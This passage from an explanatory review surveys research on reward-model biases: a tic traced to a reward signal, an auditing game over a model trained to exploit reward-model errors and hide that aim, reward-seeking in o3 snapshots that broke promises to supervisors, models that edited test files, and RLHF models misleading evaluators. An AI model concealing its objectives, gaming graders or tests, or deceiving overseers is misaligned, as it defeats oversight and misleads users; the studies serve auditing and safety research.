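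The company used Codex, its coding agent, to search the reinforcement learning records and compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

Comparing answers to the same task rules out the explanation that certain tasks both lead to mentions of goblins and earn high scores, but it does not show that the word itself raised the score. Answers with goblins may have been more playful overall, and the signal may have rewarded that. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and rescoring the answer would separate these explanations, but OpenAI does not describe such a test. The distinction hardly matters for the policy, because training makes the whole high-scoring answer more likely, including any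 mention of goblins.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the model was using the Nerdy prompt, but the model also mentioned goblins without the prompt. To find out whether the habit was spreading, the company tracked these mentions during training, and they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from one setting to the other, and it describes a loop that can reinforce such habits. Some rewarded answers contain the tic, so the model produces it more often. Developers then train the model to imitate some of its own answers, which makes the tic more common again.

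This also explains how GPT-5.5 acquired the habit, although OpenAI never offered that model with the Nerdy personality. The company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the faulty reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. The examples it had learned to imitate contained many goblins and gremlins, and the investigators also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had after the Nerdy personality was retired. As a stopgap, OpenAI gave the model a written rule in Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes it: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant.

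The goblin case gives better evidence about its cause than the GPT-4o update does, because OpenAI looked at the scores themselves. The responsible signal was also about as easy to find as such a signal can be, because a program can count the word "goblin" once people know to look for it. Flattery is harder to trace because no single word identifies it. The audit checked which signals favoured two words and did not establish what else those signals favoured.

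Developers can look for new habits before releasing a model without knowing what those habits will be. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a method that OpenAI tried on its GPT-5 models. It takes the openings of real conversations with an earlier model, has the new model write the next reply, and automatically searches for misbehaviour. In a retrospective test, this would have exposed "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.1 before release. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, which Williams and colleagues class as a form of reward hacking. The method was less reliable at predicting how common the behaviour would be. For GPT-5.4 it forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2. The method examines only what the model does, so tracing a habit to a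 reward signal would still take an audit like the one for goblins.

### A model built to exploit reward-model errors

Nobody knows every fault in a deployed model, so nobody can tell how many an investigation missed. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an experiment that avoids this problem. One group of researchers deliberately trained a fault into a model, and four other teams tried to find it.

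The first group invented 52 reward biases. One was that reward models give high scores to recipes that include chocolate, even when the recipe is for an omelette. The researchers used documents written by a language model to teach Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's chatbots, that reward models really have these biases. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the 52. The model also exploited the other five, which appeared only in the documents, and new ones that the researchers introduced during testing. The only link between these behaviours was the model's belief that reward models score them highly. Anthropic concluded that the model had learned a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models favour.

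At first the model readily admitted this. To make the audit harder, the researchers trained it never to reveal the reasons for its behaviour, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

The four teams knew nothing about this training. After an open-ended investigation, they received one example of the model's odd behaviour and had to explain its root cause and list other bad behaviours with the same cause. Three teams correctly blamed reward-model errors and identified the 52 biases. All three had access to a sample of the training data, which included the documents about reward models. The fourth team, which had no access to the data, failed.

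The teams found some clues by questioning the model. It rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When auditors wrote the start of its answer as a private note about what not to mention, the model sometimes continued the note by writing that it should avoid mentioning reward models. But the teams' breakthrough came when they found the documents. They could then read the list of biases or ask the model for it.

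The fastest success took one researcher 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked at which features became active, and found one that responded to the documents about reward biases. Anthropic later found that searching the training data for text similar in meaning to the same sentence worked equally well.

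The sparse autoencoder did reveal more than a text search when the starting point was a single odd answer, a recipe for an omelette with chocolate. A text search based on that answer returned only recipes. But while the model was writing the recipe, features for reward-model biases were active alongside those for cooking. Switching the bias features on and off changed whether the model added chocolate, which is evidence that they helped cause it.

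The game shows that auditors can sometimes recover a hidden objective, but it gives little evidence of how often they would succeed elsewhere. Four teams are too few to compare methods, and Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from their relative performance. It also points out that real training data may not contain a small set of documents that explains the whole fault. The teams audited a policy, and because the biases were fictional, there was no reward model with these 52 faults to inspect.

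### The open replication

Nine months later, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B so that anyone could study it. They used the same documents but replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy directly on pairs of better and worse answers. An answer's reward was the number of biases it exploited.

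| | Original, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Replication, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits biases held out of training | Yes | Yes |
| Favours newly described biases more when a source attributes them to reward models | Preference grew by 11 points during training | Small increase, within the margin of error |
| Reveals the biases when made to write the user's side of a conversation | 1.2% of attempts | Almost never |
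| Reveals them when completing a text about "the assistant" | 11.4% of attempts | Almost never |
| Human auditing teams | Three of four succeeded | Not tried |

The second row is the stricter test of whether the model pursues high reward for its own sake. The training documents described all the original biases, including the held-out ones, so a model might exploit those because they are familiar. In this test, the model reads a news article that describes a new preference and attributes it either to reward models or to someone else, such as a mathematician. A model that pursues reward should follow the preference more often when it is attributed to reward models. Haiku increasingly did so as training went on, but the evidence for Llama is weak.

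When Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model to imitate only high-reward answers, it exploited the held-out biases less than it had after training on the documents alone. They suspect their filter let through some examples that could have exploited a held-out bias but did not, which would have taught the model not to exploit it.

After training to keep its secret, the Llama model almost never confessed under automated questioning, even when the questioner already knew the secret. A publicly available sparse autoencoder provided a possible clue, a feature that was active both when the model exploited various biases and when it processed the documents describing them. But the feature also responded to chemistry and other technical text, and since no team played an auditing game with this model, it is unclear whether the feature would have led auditors to the secret.

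Learning from documents may have made these models easier to audit. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, including sycophantic deference, and had an AI agent investigate them. Models that had learned the behaviour from documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from demonstrations. A chatbot that picks up a reward bias in RLHF learns it from scores on its own answers, not from documents that describe it.

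Anthropic has also begun auditing models without a planted fault. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the company examined Claude Opus 4 for sycophancy and hidden goals before release.

### Models that act on what the grader rewards

Anthropic's model sought high reward because researchers had trained it to. In July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that ordinary reinforcement learning can also push models toward seeking high reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they studied whether a model acts on its beliefs about the grader, meaning whatever scores its output, which they call reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that pursues high scores behaves the same as one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what the developers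 want.

The researchers therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They began with harmless choices of programming style, such as whether to build a list with a loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is then

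gap = share of comprehensions when the grader wants them and users do not − share when users want them and the grader does not

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The two parties' preferences have to conflict because, in earlier trials, the documents described only one party's preference and models assumed that the others shared it. A model trying to please users could therefore look like one trying to please the grader.

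To test the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right target in nearly every comparison, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader.

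They then applied the method to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The gap changed much less when the conflict did not involve the grader, so it is unlikely that later snapshots were simply more responsive to the documents. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

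A further experiment tested honesty instead of programming style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but then turned out to need that tool to finish its task. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finished tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other set, the two are reversed.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader was said to reward finished tasks | Broke its promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
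|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The 87% is close to how often the late snapshot broke its promise before reading any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to deceive. The belief that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour, even though the same documents said the company's leadership preferred finished tasks. In one selected example from the other condition, the model recalled that leadership treats broken commitments as failures. It then reasoned that the grader would run tests, made the promise and broke it. A second task, in which the model could succeed by falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

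Training that rewards cheating strengthens the tendency. Redwood Research, another AI safety group, supplied two models that had learned to pass programming tests by editing the test files. On one style choice in short coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. The documents mentioned none of the tricks these models had learned, which suggests the models had acquired a broader tendency to satisfy graders.

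This study has better controls than the deployed cases, since the copies it compares differ only in what the documents say. But the increase over training comes from a single run, and the snapshots are not the o3 that OpenAI released. The tasks were mostly short. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust their documents and training recipe many times to get reliable results, so a small gap in a new model might only mean that the model had not adopted the beliefs. The style experiments involved an automated code grader, and the study does not show how far chatbots act on beliefs about a reward model trained on human preferences.

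If chatbots learn to seek reward itself, biases in the reward model become harder to find by watching the chatbot. A chatbot that has only learned to flatter will also flatter in tests, but one that seeks reward may stop when it believes the grader is checking for flattery. Højmark and colleagues expect further training to be a weak remedy, because it can teach such a model what the new grader rewards without changing the model's aim.

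## What people reward when they compare answers

A reward model that gives flattery high scores may have learned this from its raters' choices. Several large collections of human comparisons are public, so researchers can check what the chosen answers have in common without using a reward model.

### Agreement with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five chatbots made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found that all five were sycophantic. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. All five chatbots had learned from human feedback, so the researchers then examined the comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected at Anthropic.

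They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness comparisons and had GPT-4 judge which answer in each pair was more truthful, more assertive, friendlier and so on, for 23 properties. A logistic regression then estimated how much each property contributed to people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of the property, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and each α is that property's weight. This is a Bradley-Terry reward model with 23 readable inputs. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it was not trained on, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

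The properties with the largest effects each raised an answer's chance of being chosen only from 50% to about 56%. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive properties, although an authoritative tone was more predictive in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

Even so, a 56% chance corresponds to a score gap of 0.24 points. By the amplification formula, that gap would raise the share of sycophantic answers from 10% to 27% at β = 0.2 and to 93% at β = 0.05.

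The regression is weaker evidence about flattery than it first appears, because GPT-4 judged which answer agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", and an answer can do that by respecting a reasonable wish, such as a request for a vegetarian recipe. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, similarly criticize the whole field for not measuring whether people perceive the answers it studies as sycophantic.

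### Convincing falsehoods against corrections

A second experiment by Sharma and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by using cases where agreeing with the user meant saying something false. They collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty, based on the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. For each one, a user states the misconception and asks for a comment. One answer agrees persuasively, another corrects the user and explains why, and a third only corrects the user.

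Five crowdworkers compared the agreeing answer with the explained correction for each misconception. They did not hold the misconceptions and could not look anything up. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

The reward model used to train Claude 2 showed a similar weakness. It had learned from human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. It usually scored corrections that included an explanation above sycophantic answers, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Against corrections without an explanation, it scored the sycophantic answer higher 95% of the time.

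The 95% figure may reflect a preference for explanation as much as for agreement, since the bare corrections gave no reasons. The sycophantic answers were also unusually persuasive, because the researchers used a reward model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts. The researchers also warn that a few of the misconceptions may be true. Any that are would probably be among the hardest, which makes the 45% figure less certain.

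### Optimising against Claude 2's reward model

Sharma and colleagues also measured how this reward model affected a policy, with mixed results. Best-of-N sampling, up to N = 32, reduced two kinds of sycophancy: adopting a user's wrong answer and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But the same reward model led to less sycophantic responses when the researchers began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for the truth and the assistant promised it. The reward model could apparently detect sycophancy but penalised it less without that exchange.

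During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise a text more when the user said they liked it. The model was already somewhat sycophantic before this stage, so earlier training had contributed too. Sharma and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning would have removed the sycophancy if the reward model had strongly discouraged it.

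The shortfall was clearest when researchers told a model to be sycophantic and sampled 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions. For about 25% of the misconceptions, none of the sampled answers was truthful, so even a perfect judge of truth would have had to pick a sycophantic one. Claude 2's reward model picked a sycophantic answer for about 75%.

More recent evidence also points to the later stages of training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 snapshots from five families of open models. The tendency to drop an answer when the user objects was largely absent from models that had only learned to continue text, but present in every model with further training. That training includes imitating example answers as well as learning from comparisons, so the result does not show that raters are the cause.

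### What seven datasets reward

A list of 23 properties cannot reveal a preference that nobody thought to include. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, let the data suggest the properties instead. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model converts each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting one answer's list from the other's represents how the two differ.
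2. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each difference using 32 features, of which about four are active for any given pair.
3. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes what distinguishes the answers. A smaller model tests the description on 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard descriptions that fail.
4. A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant.

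The first three steps do not use people's choices, so they show which preferences a dataset could measure at all. If both answers in every pair are polite, no number of votes will reveal whether people like politeness. The fourth step shows which preferences people expressed. The researchers applied the method to seven datasets, and these are some of the effects they found:

| Dataset | Property of the answer | Change in chance of winning |
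|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's comparisons | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering | −14 points |
| Anthropic's comparisons | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| PRISM | Will not give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
| PRISM | States a definite opinion instead of staying neutral | −8 points |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 points |
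| Community Alignment | Stays optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 points |

Raters in Anthropic's data penalized uncertainty, perhaps because they wanted a real answer where one was possible. A reward model trained on their choices could learn to mark down any admission of doubt, even a justified one. This may also help explain why Bai and colleagues' reward model scored the flawed Electoral College answer above an admission of ignorance.

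On average, the features achieved 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing, and 84% of the improvement possible with the full embeddings. Their share of the reward model's improvement ranged from 93% on LMArena to 30% on Anthropic's comparisons. Sharma and colleagues had nearly matched a reward model on part of the same Anthropic data with their 23 properties. One likely reason for the difference is that GPT-4 read the prompt as well as the answers and judged properties such as relevance and truthfulness, whereas Movva and colleagues used only the answers.

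Their method is also a poor guide to whether people reward truth, because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness and the researchers removed questions with an objectively right answer. They also caution that a feature may correlate with people's choices without causing them. Still, when annotators had explained their choices in writing, 60% of the explanations matched at least one feature active for that pair, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

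### Raters who want opposite things

The same property can help an answer in one dataset and hurt it in another. Flippant jokes helped on Reddit, where users vote on one another's comments, and on LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers. They hurt among Anthropic's hired crowdworkers. Reddit users liked a critical stance that emphasised harms, but annotators for Community Alignment disliked it. Such a stance is the opposite of flattery, so not all raters prefer pleasing answers.

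Differences between datasets come from the answers being compared as well as from the people comparing them. PRISM and Community Alignment both instructed annotators to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style and in whether they engaged with the question. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers meant to express diverse values, so they differed more in content. Developers who combine such datasets may be training on contradictory labels.

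LMArena users' votes against refusals are the clearest case of people rewarding something developers do not want. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, Movva and colleagues found correct refusals of toxic requests, often paired with an answer containing unsafe content. Voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer.

The researchers then tested whether a reward model learns this preference. They trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the LMArena votes, and it scored 8.9% on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%. After they reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature and trained again, it scored 46.2%. Its scores in the other domains changed by no more than the margin of error. Because only the labels changed, this is much stronger evidence than a correlation would be that the votes caused the low safety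 score.

### Evaluators who became worse at spotting errors

Raters' reliability also depends on the answers they judge, and RLHF changes those answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge answers from the same language models before and after RLHF. In one task, a model chose one of two answers to a question on a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators hired online had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases.

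| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgments, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on LMArena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

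After RLHF, evaluators approved more of the models' answers, but the answers were correct only slightly more often. In the second row, evaluators ended up judging correctness less accurately than a coin toss would.

Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setup, made more errors after RLHF. They had not become careless, since they spent about as long on each answer as before. When Wen and colleagues trained models to maximise true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the wrong answers misled people far less often. The likely cause was therefore the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning in general.

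The models had learned to make errors harder to find. On the reading task, they invented more convincing evidence, picked out misleading quotations and argued more consistently for wrong options. Their incorrect programs were harder to read, yet often passed every test an evaluator wrote. One program that passed all the evaluator's tests passed 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

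These models had about seven billion parameters, and three minutes is not enough to read such a long passage properly. The programming reward was a substitute for human judgment, not a reward model trained on it. But developers often collect new comparisons on answers from a model already trained with RLHF. If raters make similar mistakes there, the new labels will contain more errors than the old ones, and the next reward model will learn from those errors.

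### Biases that raters share

Developers often check labels by measuring how often raters agree, but raters can agree because they share a bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) that working conditions could create such a bias. Many raters work for the same contractors, on similar schedules, and may see the same distressing material. Under strain, they might come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support.

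If a fraction f of judgments comes from strained raters, and strain raises the chance of choosing such an answer by δ, the overall chance becomes

p₀ + f × δ

where p₀ is the chance without strain. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47, and the score gap becomes 0.12 points. More raters working under the same conditions would not remove this shift. An agreement check could even improve. Two raters who each choose the supportive answer 70% of the time agree on 58% of comparisons, and if strain raises both to 73%, they agree on 61%.

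Raters who share conditions can also provide less information than the same number of independent raters. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and judgments within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

All these numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence that strain has changed the choices of preference raters, and the evidence they cite on working conditions comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling. Their most direct prediction is that raters like validation more as they are exposed to more distressing content. Only companies hold the records of individual raters needed to test this.

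### From the comparisons to the score

A preference in the data matters for RLHF only if the reward model picks it up. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) measured this by regressing the reward model's scores on properties of the text. They define a property's feature imprint as the number of points it adds to the score when the other measured properties stay the same. They used GPT-4 Turbo to label 19 properties in Anthropic's 160,800 pairs. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the intended targets, and the researchers treated the other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, as possible distractions.

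Two versions of a small open reward model from the OpenAssistant project had both learned from three other datasets, but only the second had also trained on Anthropic's comparisons. The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 in the first version and 2.09 in the second, so the comparisons seem to have taught the model to reward harmlessness, as intended. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 points to 0.81. The model therefore rewarded eloquence before it saw these comparisons, and nobody could have predicted the final size of that reward from the comparisons alone.

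Even after this training, the second version scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of pairs. In 8% of pairs, the first version had matched the human choice but the second did not. Some of these disagreements may be due to labeling errors. Where both versions contradicted the human choice and GPT-4 Turbo picked one answer over the other, its pick matched the human choice only 34% of the time. But GPT-4 Turbo could share biases with the reward models, and it picked neither answer in 73% of all pairs.

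Revel and colleagues also had a language model reword 1% of the pairs without changing their meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. Of the properties they tracked, only sentiment had a significant effect. When rewording made the chosen answer less positive, the odds that the reward model stopped agreeing with the human choice rose by 13%.

### What a reward model takes from the data

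Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, separated what reward models learn as a general rule from what they only remember. They trained 25 copies of a one-billion-parameter reward model on different subsets of PRISM, and did the same with Community Alignment. Each pair of answers was in the training data of 20 copies and absent from that of the other five. Memorisation is then

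average probability given to the human choice by copies that saw the pair − the same average for copies that did not

A large difference means that a copy had to see the pair to get it right.

The reward models exaggerated some preferences. People usually prefer longer answers and answers that comply with the request, and the reward models relied on both properties more heavily for unseen pairs than for pairs in their training data. They had largely memorised the exceptions, such as a short answer or a refusal that people preferred. In RLHF, the policy produces new answers, for which the reward model has no memorised exceptions, so it relies on the general preference for length and compliance.

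The copies also learned from accidental features of the datasets. In PRISM, they favoured the style of particular chatbots, and the strongest predictor of how well they ranked a pair was which chatbots had written the two answers. In Community Alignment, they did much worse on unseen pairs from less educated raters. Nearly all of these raters had joined in a second round of recruitment, and Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in their English or topics that would explain the result.

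Other preferences did not carry over to unseen pairs. When raters strongly preferred one answer, copies that had seen the pair predicted the choice well, but copies that had not seen it predicted strong preferences little better than weak ones. The copies were also much worse at predicting unseen choices in which only the preferred answer had accepted the user's framing without question. Raters favored this form of sycophancy in the data, but the reward models did not reliably learn it as a general rule.

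These findings are associations, and the measured properties explained only about a third to two-thirds of the variation in the results. Because only five copies represent the unseen case, the estimate for any single pair is also rough. The conclusions were the same for a larger model from the same family.

Even an accurate reading of the preference data can leave us unable to predict how a reward model will score other answers. Annotators for Community Alignment strongly disfavoured answers that emphasised sustainability, although 75% of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. A reward model trained on these comparisons could learn to penalise irrelevance, or to penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it. Both rules fit the comparisons, so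 finding out which one the model learned requires testing it on questions where sustainability is relevant.

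## Tests of reward models for known faults

Researchers can test whether a reward model rewards a property by changing only that property in a response and comparing the scores. For example, they might take a correct answer, rewrite it in a more confident tone without changing its points, and score both versions, which form a counterfactual pair. If the versions differ only in tone, any gap between their scores comes from the tone.

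Testers can also edit the prompt. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) argues that sycophancy in chatbots calls for this kind of test, because a sycophantic model is one that would have answered differently if the user had taken another view. Its tests vary the user's stance and keep the facts in the prompt the same. Few edits change only what they are meant to change, so the strength of the evidence depends on what else changed.

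Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five open reward models for five kinds of bias, which they then tried to remove. Three come from Skywork, including the RewardBench 2 leader, an 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.1. Malik and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI trained the fourth, also on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The fifth is a 2023 OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, an older kind of language model. It does about as well as guessing on RewardBench 2, so its results are weak evidence about the reward models that developers use today.

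### Length

For the length test, Fein and colleagues used school mathematics problems, because a solution can be made longer and stay correct. They had a Llama model attempt each problem 100 times, and kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. A reward model with no length bias would prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct solution was the original or the longer version.

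| Reward model | Preferred the short correct solution to the wrong one | Preferred the long correct solution to the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (DeBERTa) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork 0.6B (Qwen) | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork 8B (Qwen) | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Allen Institute 8B (Llama) | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork 8B (Llama), the leader | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The OpenAssistant model has the familiar bias toward long answers. It could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when they were about equally long, but it usually picked the correct one when it was much longer. The four newer models are biased against long answers. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect. Padding a correct solution lowered the accuracy of the Allen Institute's model by 25 points.

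A reward model is at fault if it scores a long-winded correct solution to a school problem below a wrong answer. Scoring it below a short correct solution may be reasonable, because the long one may really be worse. Some of the drop in score may also come from mistakes in the long versions, since a fairly small model wrote them.

Without the controlled test, the newer models would seem to have the old bias towards length. All five reward models tend to score longer answers higher across RewardBench 2, with rank correlations from 0.27 for the leader to 0.61 for the OpenAssistant model. But those figures pool answers to different prompts, and the longer answers may be better. Fein and colleagues also correlated score with length among 64 answers to the same prompt. For the four newer models, the average correlation ran from −0.06 to 0.13 on general requests and from −0.02 to 0.03 on mathematics.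 A reward model can therefore score longer answers higher on one kind of prompt but not on another.

### Stated uncertainty

The next test put a hedge in front of short answers, such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". If C is a correct answer, I an incorrect one and U the hedge, Fein and colleagues hold that the scores should follow this order:

r(C) ≥ r(C + U) ≥ r(I + U) ≥ r(I)

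A plain correct answer is the most useful. A hedged wrong answer is better than a plain wrong one, because it warns the user.

They checked the order on four sets of multiple-choice questions. A hedge on the correct answer reduced the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average, with a range from 9.4 points for the OpenAssistant model to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. These are the leader's results, where an ideal reward model would have 100% throughout:

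| Questions | Preferred a hedged correct answer to a plain wrong one | Preferred a hedged wrong answer to a plain wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 26.5% | 0.7% |
| MMLU (57 academic subjects) | 46.3% | 2.4% |
| PlausibleQA (facts, with plausible wrong answers) | 66.8% | 8.3% |
| BigBench (mixed reasoning tasks) | 43.0% | 10.0% |

On three of the four sets, the leading reward model scored an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged correct one more than half the time. A policy trained on these scores would learn to stop hedging, whether or not its answers were right.

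A reward model's bias against hedging would do less harm if it weakened on questions the model gets wrong. The leader's bias was nearly as strong on those questions. It preferred the plain version of a correct answer to the hedged version 93% to 100% of the time on questions it had ranked correctly, and 87% to 100% of the time on the others. But a reward model can learn to reward hedging when it is warranted. The Allen Institute's model did much better on PlausibleQA, where the two figures were 85% and 24%.

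The leader did better on another test. Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers, then correlated the highest-scoring label with whether the reward model had ranked the correct answer first. The correlation was 0.35 for the leader, the highest of the five, and zero for the OpenAssistant model. How much the leader rewards confidence thus depends on how the answer expresses it, and a test that uses one stock phrase may partly measure a penalty for that phrase.

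### Answer position and writing style

Fein and colleagues also moved the correct option through positions A to D in multiple-choice questions. Across positions, the standard deviation of accuracy was 15 to 28 points for the OpenAssistant model, depending on the question set, and 0.8 to 7.6 points for the leader. When the options were written in a sentence instead of a lettered list, the leader's accuracy on school mathematics differed by 24 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last, but its accuracy on BigBench did not differ. The newer models generally favoured the first option, and the OpenAssistant model the last. Reward models are rarely trained on multiple-choice questions, but users do ask chatbots to choose between options they list.

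The test for writing style asked whether reward models favour text that sounds like a particular language model. Fein and colleagues took ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and calculated, for each of 4,800 answers,

log-probability per byte under one model − median of the same figure under the other nine

A high value means the answer is more typical of that model than of the rest. The correlation between this value and the score had an average strength of about 0.1, which corresponds to roughly 1% of the variation in how answers rank. The strongest correlation was 0.37, between the smallest Skywork reward model's scores and the style of Qwen2.5-7B.

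This is the weakest of the five findings because the test did not control for the content of the answers. All five reward models favoured text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, and the three from Skywork penalised text typical of Llama 2, a model from 2023. The reward models may be responding to style, as Fein and colleagues believe, or to quality, since newer models may assign higher probability to better answers. Comparing scores for the same answer rewritten in several models' styles would separate the two explanations.

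### Agreement with the user

To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues added the opinion "I think the answer is ..." to the question and had the reward models score one-line answers. These answers contain no arguments, so persuasive writing cannot explain the results, though it might explain those that Sharma and colleagues got using misconceptions.

They first scored the options with each reward model without any opinion in the prompt, and kept only the questions on which the correct option scored highest. On the other questions, favoring the user's answer might be sensible, since the user's opinion can be evidence when the reward model cannot identify the right answer.

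When a reward model favours an answer the user suggested, the agreement is regressive if that answer is wrong and progressive if it is correct. The ideal rate is 0% for regressive agreement and 100% for progressive agreement. Tests of chatbots use the terms a little differently. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), progressive sycophancy means changing a wrong answer to a correct one, whereas here the reward model had the right answer from the start.

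Suppose the question is which city is the capital of Australia (the scores here are invented). Without an opinion in the prompt, "The answer is Canberra" scores 2.0, "The answer is Sydney" scores 1.2 and the other options score less, so the question passes the filter. If the user then adds "I think the answer is Sydney" and the scores become 1.4 for Canberra and 1.7 for Sydney, that counts as regressive agreement. If the user instead adds "I think the answer is Canberra" and Canberra scores highest, that counts as progressive agreement.

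| Reward model | Agreed with a user who was wrong | Agreed with a user who was right |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (DeBERTa) | 63.3% | 60.2% |
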